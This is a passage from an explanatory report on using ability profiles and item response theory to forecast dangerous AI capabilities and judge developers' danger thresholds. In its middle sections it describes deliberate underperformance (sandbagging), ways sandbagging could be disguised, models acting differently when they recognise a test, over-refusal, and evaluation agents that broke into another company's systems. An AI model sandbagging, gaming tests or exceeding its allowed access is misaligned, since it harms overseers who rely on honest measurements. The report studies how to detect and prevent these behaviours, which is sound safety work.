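Choosing harmless test questions doesn't fully solve this problem. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model described earlier to the answers of 192 AI models on eight safety benchmarks. Models that refused more of the harmful requests in two of the benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, also tended to refuse more of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests in OR-Bench-Hard. The correlations were between 0.67 and 0.77 in size. A question about a failed virus culture could easily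 be refused by mistake in the same way, so a model that refuses too readily can lose marks on a virology test even if it knows the virology.

Whether refusals should count depends on what the evaluator is deciding. To decide whether a model needs safeguards, the evaluator needs to measure the model's ability without them, because a score that safeguards have lowered can't show whether they are necessary. That ability is also what someone could get by stealing the model, retraining an open-weight one, or finding a prompt that gets past the refusals.

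An evaluator estimating what an ordinary user can get from the product today should measure the model's ability with safeguards on, and allow for users who retry after a refusal. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, a user who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer.

The most direct way to measure ability without safeguards is to test a version of the model without trained refusals, like the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI gave SecureBio. If the evaluator can't get one, demand levels allow a partial correction. Suppose a test has 50 questions at level 3 and 50 at level 5, and a model would pass 90% of the level 3 questions and 40% of the level 5 questions if it answered them all, or 65% overall. The model refuses 40 of the level 5 questions. It passes 45 of the level 3 questions and four of the ten level 5 questions it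 answers. Those are pass rates of 90% and 40%, and averaging them gives the 65% it would have scored without refusals.

| Treatment of the 40 refusals | Estimated pass rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 49% |
| Leave them out | 82% |
| Assume the pass rate for answered questions at the same level | 65% |

The last method gives the right answer here because, at level 5, the refused questions are no harder than the answered ones. If the model refused the questions that needed the rarest facts, the estimate would still be too high. The estimate is also imprecise, since a pass rate based on ten questions has a margin of error of about 30 points.

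### Propensity scales

Including the model's tendency to refuse might improve the forecast. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* extends the ADeLe approach to such propensities. More ability never hurts, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is the best choice because it is worth most on average, at $15, but a very cautious model would take the $10 and a reckless one would gamble on the $500.

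Each question therefore has a band of suitable propensities instead of a single demand level. The chance of success is

P = A × σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ))

where σ(x) is the logistic function 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), θ is the model's propensity, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band. The curve is shaped like a hill. If r is half the width of the band and a is the basic steepness, then a′ = a + exp(1/r) − 1 and A = 1/σ(a′r)². These adjustments make the peak exactly 1 and keep the chance of success at either limit close to 50%, however narrow the band.

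In the example, the band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. With a basic steepness of 1, a model at −1 is certain to choose correctly. The chance falls to 90% at 0, 54% at 1 and 17% at 2.

The paper tested four propensities: an artificial preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one doesn't know about. GPT-4.1 assigned the bands. For each propensity, twelve models answered about 250 multiple-choice questions, which the researchers made easy to minimise the effect of ability. System prompts pushed the models towards seven levels, from −3 to 3. In most cases, the measured propensity had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the prompted level, but a Nemotron model hardly responded to prompts about introversion (a correlation of 0.12).

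Adding propensities improved forecasts slightly. In one test of 360 questions about short passages, half were unanswerable from the passage. Adding a rating for ultracrepidarianism (the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge) to the 18 demand levels raised the average AUROC by just under 0.02. On six benchmarks from the ADeLe battery, adding three propensity ratings raised it by 0.019 when the benchmark was absent from the training data. The gain was only 0.0015 when the benchmark was present, which could easily be due to chance.

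None of the four scales measures refusal. Prudence comes closest, but a prudent model holds back because it doesn't know the answer, whereas a model that refuses may know it.

A refusal scale for dangerous-capability tests wouldn't need the hill-shaped curve, because a model can fail such a test by being too reluctant but not by being too willing. The band therefore has no upper limit, so the second logistic factor becomes 1 and the curve is the same kind as for an ability. An evaluator could multiply the chance that the model answers by the chance that an answer is correct. A model that answers 60% of the time and is right in 70% of its answers would have a 42% chance of passing. The hill would be more useful for judging how well a model handles borderline requests, where the best response helps with the safe part and withholds the rest.

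To apply a refusal scale, an annotator would have to rate how dangerous each request looks, which none of the 18 ADeLe scales covers. Results from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest that this could work. Much of the difference between models on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard comes from a single factor, which they call refusal strictness. But AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, belongs mainly to a separate factor that correlates at 0.65 with the first, so one number for each model may not be enough. If a model refuses every question, no refusal scale can reveal what it knows, because there are no answers to grade.

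### Removed knowledge

Developers can also try to limit a model's dangerous knowledge by leaving certain texts out of its training data or by using unlearning, which is further training meant to remove what the model knows about chosen topics.

The natural sciences scale is too broad to show such a gap. The evaluator would need results on some virology questions to find it and correct the forecast, as in the earlier laboratory troubleshooting example.

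Those results wouldn't show whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only stopped using it. An evaluator with fine-tuning access could train the model on correct answers to some of the virology questions, then test it on others that need different facts. If its score on the new questions rose sharply, much of the knowledge was probably still there, and the higher score would be a better estimate of its ability without safeguards.

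Even if a model has lost the virology facts a task requires, a trained virologist could supply them. The model's profile from harmless questions may then predict its usefulness to that virologist better than its unaided virology score does.

As an alternative to unlearning, Zhou and colleagues suggest making the model refuse or fail any question whose demands exceed chosen levels. This would be a crude safeguard with the current scales, because blocking level 5 questions in the natural sciences would affect astronomy graduate students as much as anyone working with viruses. A user might also get around the limit by splitting a level 5 request into several level 3 ones.

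### Deliberate underperformance

A refusal is visible in the transcript, but a deliberate wrong answer can look like a real mistake. Researchers use the term "sandbagging" for deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. A model might sandbag because of its instructions or training, or to avoid restrictions that a high score would bring.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for sandbagging with person-fit statistics, which psychologists use to spot cheating and careless answers in exams. These statistics measure how plausible a pattern of passes and failures is, given the test-taker's estimated ability. The usual one is

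l_z = (L − E) / S

where L is the logarithm of the probability of the observed pattern, E is the value of L one would expect at that ability, and S is its standard deviation. Strongly negative values mean that the test-taker failed too many easy questions and passed too many hard ones.

For example, suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of ten easy questions and a 30% chance of passing each of ten hard ones. If it passes nine easy questions and three hard ones, l_z is 0. If it passes six of each, its score is still 12 out of 20, but l_z is −3.8. A model that lowered its results on easy and hard questions alike would look like a weaker model answering honestly, and l_z would stay near 0.

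In the experiment, system prompts told models that they were being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. The instruction applied to every question, only to questions in the model's weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The prompts were framed as a plain instruction, a persona or an incentive. The models answered 196 HarmBench questions in each run, and the check flagged any run with an l_z of −0.87 or below. That cutoff also flags 10% of genuine models.

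| Where the model became more cautious | Plain | Persona | Incentive | All runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its weakest harm category | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| After a trigger phrase | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Every question | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

The check therefore caught at least 80% of selective sandbagging with every framing, but only about a third of uniform sandbagging. A second test caught 84% of uniform runs by estimating the model's position on the safety scale from 40 questions and comparing it with an earlier estimate for the same model. Together, the two tests caught between 94% and 97% of runs in all three conditions.

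These rates come from small samples. If a check catches eight runs out of ten, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 94%. False alarms would also be common if sandbagging were rare. If five models in 100 underperformed selectively and the check caught 90% of them, it would flag four or five of those models and nine or ten of the other 95. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove sandbagging.

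The experiment measured safe behaviour, not dangerous ability. The prompts told the models to be more cautious, which raised their scores on the safety benchmark. To hide its knowledge of biology, a model has to give wrong answers that look like genuine mistakes, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't test models trained to evade detection, which they acknowledge might be harder to catch.

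The l_z statistic can be used on dangerous-capability tests because it needs only a probability of success for each question. ADeLe assessors can supply these probabilities even for questions that no other model has attempted. But the probabilities must be well calibrated for the hazardous domain, or an honest model will look suspicious. Refusals and removed knowledge can produce the same pattern, because both make a model fail questions that should be easy for it. Evaluators should therefore separate refusals from other failures before calculating l_z.

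The comparison with past ability is harder to apply to a new model, which has no earlier results. The model's ADeLe profile could serve as the baseline if the model had no reason to underperform on ordinary questions. But a low score on hazardous tasks might have a cause other than deliberate underperformance, a weakness this comparison shares with any other forecast across domains.

Zhou and colleagues warn that public rubrics could make sandbagging more convincing. A dishonest provider could use the demand levels to choose which questions a strong model should fail. If the model failed most questions above level 3 and passed most of those below, its results would resemble those of an honest, weaker model, and l_z would probably not reveal the deception. Keeping some questions private wouldn't prevent this, because the provider could rate new questions with the same rubrics. An honest earlier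 measurement would help detect the sandbagging, as would the retraining test for removed knowledge.

### Awareness of being tested

A model may work out for itself that it is being tested. If it underperforms only on questions that look like test questions, its behaviour resembles the trigger condition, in which the trigger affected only some questions and the response-pattern check caught 29 of 30 runs. But if every question in a biology test looks artificial, the model may underperform on all of them, and the check will probably miss it.

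Evaluators can reduce this risk by mixing hazardous-domain tasks with ordinary ones. They could also write pairs of tasks with the same demand profile, one worded like an exam question and the other like a message from a real user. If the model did consistently better on one version, awareness of being tested might be the cause, and the matched demands would rule out some other explanations.

A profile may also no longer describe the model tested on the hazardous task if the model has changed since the profile was measured. Many evaluators reach a model through an online service, and the provider can change what it runs without changing the model's name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared new answers from 16 online models with stored ones and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. One service gave different results from two months earlier on 33.6% of questions in a truthfulness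 benchmark, while the researchers expected 2% from ordinary variation.

### Unintended routes

Demand levels describe the solution an annotator has in mind, but an agent may find an easier one. Suppose a hacking puzzle is meant to require breaking a difficult cipher, and the annotator rates it 5 for logical reasoning. If the puzzle's designer left the flag in a readable log file, an agent that can do little more than search files will pass. An agent that has memorised the solution can also pass without doing the reasoning. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into another company's systems. METR investigated that August and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

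An assessor can help detect such routes by showing which passes are surprising. If it gives an agent a 5% chance on each of 20 hard tasks, the agent should pass about one. If the tasks are independent, five or more passes would happen by chance in only about one in 400 evaluations, so the evaluator should read those transcripts. One surprising pass is weak evidence, since the agent has a 64% chance of passing at least one of the 20 tasks without using such a route.

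The correction depends on whether the shortcut would exist outside the test. A pass that relied on a forgotten log file is not evidence that the agent can break ciphers, so the evaluator should discard the pass and repair the puzzle. But if an attacker could use the same shortcut against a real target, the pass is evidence of danger and the task's original rating was too high.

ADeLe's levels are meant to be independent of any model's performance, and changing a rating after seeing the results weakens that independence. Evaluators should judge how well the method predicts by its original forecasts, and use the corrected levels only for later models.

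### The ceiling at level 5

No question in ADeLe v1.0 is rated above 5, and several scales have few questions rated 5, according to counts in the ADeLe team's essay.

| Scale | Questions rated 5 |
|---|---|
| Verbal Expression | 1 |
| Attention and Scan | 19 |
| Identifying Relevant Information | 23 |
| Volume | 48 |
| Quantitative Reasoning | 51 |
| Calibrating Knowns and Unknowns | 61 |
| Logical Reasoning | 337 |
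| Formal Sciences | 687 |
| Natural Sciences | 699 |
| Applied Sciences | 1,390 |

A pass rate of 85% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points when measured on 19 questions, but less than 3 points when measured on 699. The battery therefore measures strong models' specialist knowledge much more precisely than their attention or their ability to pick out relevant information, which may matter more for agents.

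The battery also has few questions near the limit of what the best recent models can do. The analysis that found roughly linear trends in 21 models' profiles combined the 18 scales into ten groups. In every group, at least one model and the trend fitted to the best models had passed level 5. The analysis included no Claude models, so the true frontier may have been higher.

Forecasts for tasks harder than those in the battery depend on extrapolation. In an earlier example, a model passed 90% of tasks at level 4 and 85% at level 5, and a straight line through the log-odds put its ability at 8.8. The same line predicts that it would pass 59% of level 8 tasks. But if evaluators wrote some level 7 tasks and the model passed only 40% of them, a line through levels 5 and 7 would put its ability at 6.6 and predict a pass rate of 19% at level 8. The first line could also underestimate the model,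 and evaluators can't tell from the existing battery which forecast is closer.

Zhou and colleagues propose keeping the current rubrics and adding a second one for each scale. Annotators would use it to re-rate only the tasks already rated 5+, on a range from 5 to 10+. They also suggest adding questions based on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. They expect these questions to change the scores of older models little, because those models would fail nearly all of them. The scores of the strongest models could change considerably.

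Defining levels by human ability would still limit the scale. Under this definition, only about two people in the world could solve a level 10 task, and the expected number falls below one at level 11. If models become able to cause harm in ways that no human could, evaluators will need another way to define how demanding the tasks involved are.

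## What could a demand profile add to a judgement that a model has crossed a danger threshold?

Developers define danger thresholds by what a model would enable people to do, or would do itself. None of the three thresholds below mentions a level of reasoning or knowledge, so an evaluator needs several more steps to get from a demand profile to a judgement that a model has crossed one.

### How developers word their thresholds

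The biology and autonomy thresholds in the table come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has no threshold for cyber operations. The cyber threshold is the "High" level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at that level, and at the next level, "Critical", it also requires them during development.

| Domain | Developer | Threshold, paraphrased |
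|---|---|---|
| Biology | Anthropic | With the model, a well-resourced team could develop and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| Cyber | OpenAI | The model removes an existing bottleneck to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
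| Autonomy | Anthropic | The model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI has automated research |

Each threshold depends on facts outside the model. The biology threshold compares a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes with a similar team that has only the AI models of 2023. The cyber threshold depends on how well targets defend themselves. The wording of thresholds also changes. Anthropic revised its biology threshold in May 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its whole framework.

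An ability score might do little to settle a dispute over the autonomy threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Anthropic's decision that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, hasn't crossed that threshold. He cites METR's estimate that AI has made AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. The measure in Anthropic's policy is a doubling of progress in AI capabilities, which isn't the same as a doubling of researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) had conceded in February that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. The two sides disagree about the model's effect on a company's research, and a better measurement of the model's logical reasoning wouldn't resolve that.

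### From a task rating to a threshold

An evaluator who wanted to base a verdict on demand profiles would have to go through five steps:

1. Rate the hazardous-domain tasks on the 18 scales.
2. Forecast which of them the model will pass.
3. Argue that a model that passes them can supply something a dangerous actor lacks, such as skill at troubleshooting.
4. Argue that a particular actor could use that help and has, or could get, everything else.
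5. Argue that the actor's chance of causing the harm rises enough to meet the threshold.

ADeLe covers the first two steps. It also helps with the third, because a profile describes what passing a task requires. The other steps need different evidence, such as trials with people. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as non-experts using only the internet. That result supports the third step but doesn't establish the fourth, since AI gave novices no significant advantage in completing the work in the laboratory trial described earlier.

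The fourth step also depends on how the developer releases the model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. The two therefore have the same ability profile, apart from refusals, but Fable gives the public much less help with dangerous tasks than Mythos would.

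### The nearest official use

The closest that ADeLe has come to regulation is a proposal to use it to measure models' generality and competence rather than their danger. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of "general-purpose" models, which it defines by their "significant generality" and their competence at a wide range of tasks, but it doesn't say how to measure either. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose using ADeLe in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study they wrote for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Several of them also developed ADeLe. The study sets no official cut-off and doesn't represent the Commission's position.

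Burden and colleagues use four domains: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. A model's score in each is its ADeLe ability. They recommend tying the ADeLe levels to human results, so that one person in 1,000 can actually solve a level 3 task. A few dozen answers per question would be enough for the lower levels. Checking a level 5 question directly would take about 100,000 people, so they suggest extrapolating from easier questions or recruiting experts. The choice of people also matters, because a science question looks much easier if scientists answer it.

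The last step is to combine the four scores and compare the result with a cut-off. Burden and colleagues illustrated this with the 15 models in the original ADeLe study, using the existing levels without the human correction. The table shows how many models qualify by the arithmetic mean.

| Cut-off | Models that qualify | Models that drop out at this cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 8 | – |
| 3.75 | 5 | Llama-3.1-405B, Llama-3.2-90B, DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B |
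| 4.0 | 4 | GPT-4o |
| 4.25 | 3 | DeepSeek-R1 distilled 14B |
| 4.5 | 1 | o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B |

The cut-off matters a great deal. Burden and colleagues favour about 4.0 because, they say, it admits models that people intuitively consider general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. But GPT-4o's mean in their own results is 3.90, so it would miss a cut-off of 4.0.

The type of mean hardly matters for these models. Burden and colleagues also tried the geometric and harmonic means, which penalise weak domains more heavily. At all 17 cut-offs they tested, from 1 to 5 in steps of a quarter, every model falls on the same side with all three means, because its four scores are fairly even. A hypothetical model with scores of 6, 6, 6 and 2 has an arithmetic mean of 5.0, a geometric mean of 4.6 and a harmonic mean of 4.0, so it would meet a cut-off of 4.5 with the first two but not the third. Burden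 and colleagues also consider requiring a pass in three of the four domains, which this model would achieve.

For judging danger, the choice of domains is a bigger problem than the formula. A cut-off of 4.0 includes a distilled model with 14 billion parameters but excludes Llama-3.1-405B, which is nearly 30 times larger. The small model learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, but knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, and none of the four domains covers it. Using the same cut-off in a biology evaluation could place the model that knows more virology below the danger threshold.

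A companion study for the Joint Research Centre takes a statistical approach to another term in the Act, "high-impact capabilities". In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren collected the scores of 33 models on four benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that best captures how the models differ. In their example, this sum accounts for 69% of the variation. To calculate it, an evaluator multiplies each benchmark score (from 0 to 1) by its weight, adds the results and subtracts 5.25.

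| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Difficult science | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 |

A model has high-impact capabilities if it scores at least as high as a reference model. If the reference is GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, nine of the 33 models qualify.

This method takes little extra work, because developers usually run such benchmarks anyway. It also suits the legal definition, which compares a model with the most advanced ones available. Hobbhahn and colleagues would update the benchmarks and the reference model every six months. A danger threshold shouldn't move in that way, because a weapon doesn't become harder to build when rival models improve. ADeLe's fixed levels suit such a threshold better. The weighted sum also doesn't show what a model is good at. A model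 that loses ten percentage points on the science questions can make up for them by gaining 14 on mathematics, although the science might matter far more to someone developing a weapon.

### When successes are rare

Both proposals summarise what a model usually does. A danger threshold may depend on a few exceptional successes, which are much harder to forecast.

Suppose an evaluator has 100 tasks, each a critical step towards some harm, and a model can pass five of them. A predictor flags 80% of the tasks the model can pass (80% sensitivity) and clears 80% of those it can't (80% specificity).

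| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| The model can pass | 4 | 1 |
| The model can't pass | 19 | 76 |

The predictor forecasts 80 tasks correctly, but only four of the 23 successes it predicts are correct. Always predicting failure would be correct for 95 tasks but would miss every success.

Whether the missed task matters depends on the threshold. If passing any one of the 100 tasks is enough to cross it, the evaluator would learn that the model has crossed it by running the 23 flagged tasks. But if the missed task is the one step that a particular group can't manage without help, the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the model makes no difference to that group.

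Real predictors may do worse. If the forecasts for both kinds of task follow bell curves of equal width, 80% sensitivity and specificity corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.88, which is GPT-4o's result on familiar question sets. At o1's AUROC of 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks, sensitivity and specificity would both be about 65%. The predictor would then find about three of the five possible tasks and raise 33 false alarms. The evaluator could lower the threshold for flagging a task, but even the predictor with an AUROC of 0.88 would have to flag about half of the impossible tasks to catch 95% of the possible ones.

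### The cost of a success

The 50% success rate that defines an ADeLe ability is a poor guide to danger when an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring the expected cost per success instead, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On one of its cyber challenges, which involves a misused encryption scheme, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, or about $224 per success. On another, which involves moving through a network, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at about $40 per run, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such challenges as practically solved.

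These figures are averages, so an attacker might need to spend more. If each run has an independent 1.7% chance of success, spending $224 gives a 64% chance of at least one success and spending about $670 gives a 95% chance, and many criminals could afford either amount.

An ability score can make a success rate this low look like a safe margin. The model in the earlier example of characteristic curves had an ability of 4.3, and its log-odds of success fell by about 1.25 per level. If that trend continued, the model would still pass 1.7% of tasks at level 7.6, more than three levels above its ability.

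Evaluators could read the curve at 1% instead of 50%, but small errors matter much more there. Suppose an assessor forecasts a 2% chance of success on a task that costs $3.81 per run. If the true chance is 4%, a success costs $95 on average, and if it is 0.2%, a success costs about $1,900. Both errors are about two percentage points, close to the average calibration error Zhou and colleagues found on unseen tasks. At such low rates, an evaluator has to run the task many times to learn what a success would cost.

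Irregular acknowledges that the measure doesn't suit every threat. A state attacking one well-guarded system may get only a few attempts before defenders notice, so it needs a high success rate. The measure also fits biology poorly, because a failed attempt can waste weeks of laboratory work and a novice may not recognise which of a model's many answers is right. Prices also change. A challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year, but its demand profile would stay the same.

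### Choosing which tasks to run

Demand profiles could save money when tasks are expensive to run. At about $40 per run, running 100 agent tasks 25 times each would cost roughly $100,000. Running only the 23 flagged tasks from the example would cost about $23,000, and the results would show which flags were false alarms. This is the least demanding kind of forecast because the assessor only has to rank tasks reasonably well.

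Nobody would discover the missed task unless the evaluator also ran some of the cleared ones. A random sample of 20 from the 77 cleared tasks would include it only 26% of the time, but repeating such samples over many models would show how often the assessor misses something. Screening isn't worth the risk for multiple-choice questions, which cost very little to run.

### Finding gaps in a test suite

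An evaluator can use the ratings alone to find gaps in a test suite, without forecasting anything. Suppose nearly all of the 200 tasks in a biology suite require both expert knowledge and long chains of inference, and only two require level 5 knowledge but little reasoning. A model that knew the facts but reasoned badly would fail most of the suite, and the evaluator wouldn't learn that it could help a clever novice who lacks only the facts. The evaluator could see this gap in the ratings before running a model, and could write more tasks that require expert knowledge but little reasoning.

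Annotation errors are also less harmful when a profile is used to check a suite's coverage than when it is used to make a forecast. If an annotator wrongly reports a gap, the evaluator writes a few unnecessary tasks. Overrating easy tasks is more harmful, because the suite will seem to cover high levels of demand that it doesn't.

The main limitation is that the ratings can reveal gaps only on the 18 scales. A suite could have tasks at every level of every scale and still not test whether an agent can avoid detection or whether a novice can follow its laboratory advice. Evaluators should therefore start from the steps an actor would have to complete, as SOLVE+ does for cyber operations, and use the profiles to check that the tasks for each step vary enough.

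### Early warning

A model's pass rate can rise quickly between releases. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. If all the puzzles had been at the same demand level, and both models' log-odds of success had fallen by 1.25 with each level of demand, GPT-5 would have been only 0.8 levels short of passing half of them, which would have been a useful warning in August.

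The evaluator could have given the same warning from the pass rate alone, by noting that curves are steep around 27%. Demand levels add more when the worrying tasks are harder than any the model has attempted, or when nobody has run them yet. Demand levels could be particularly useful for OpenAI's Critical level, which requires safeguards during development. The ADeLe battery consists of short text questions, so a developer could run it repeatedly on an unfinished model.

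Anthropic's biology judgements show what such a warning would have to detect. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and in November 2026 it judged that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold either.

The evidence for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes from Anthropic's system card, included exercises in which experts used the model to write reports. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare earths scenario said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days,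 compared with 8.4 for reports written with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

These weaknesses resemble a lack of the abilities measured by two ADeLe scales, Calibrating Knowns and Unknowns and Identifying Relevant Information. If poor judgement is what keeps a model below the threshold, a rise on those scales could be an early sign that the barrier is weakening. This is the best case for using profiles as a warning, but the battery has few level 5 questions for either scale. High scores may also be weak evidence that a model can judge a research plan, and nobody knows what level would be high enough to worry about.

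Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below the threshold. He complains that Anthropic doesn't explain what score would have crossed it, and he doubts that its method will catch a sudden advance before it happens. A profile could also miss a sudden advance, because it extrapolates from how models failed in the past. If someone finds a way to avoid those failures, for example with a scaffold that checks every claim of novelty, the model's profile won't change unless evaluators measure it with that scaffold.

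A developer can also do without a forecast by planning as though each new model could cross the threshold, as OpenAI was doing for its High level in cybersecurity by December 2025.

### Replacing a test

The strongest argument for using profiles instead of dangerous-capability tests is that current tests are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. In its review of Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.1, the group MCNAIR criticises the reliance on evaluations that require a lot of human work. The newest automated test it knew of for the novel-weapons threshold dated from May 2026. Outsiders could repeat an ADeLe measurement much more easily than a trial that needs scarce experts. A forecast also doesn't require letting an agent attempt a cyberattack, which matters because OpenAI's agents have broken out of a test.

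Profiles might be good enough to exempt weak models. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a similar rule using ordinary benchmarks, under which a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further testing for high-impact capabilities. But this rule would have exempted DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models in their sample, which scored 49.9% because it kept running out of space before giving an answer. A profile based on the same faulty runs would have led to the same mistake. Evaluators should therefore read some of a model's transcripts before exempting it.

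For strong models, the evidence doesn't support replacing tests with forecasts. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model. Ruling them out would have required confidence that the model couldn't do certain things even rarely, which a forecast of probable failure doesn't provide. A forecast of success is more useful, because a developer could respond by adding safeguards and run the tests afterwards. If the forecast were wrong, the result would be a few weeks of some unnecessary restrictions.
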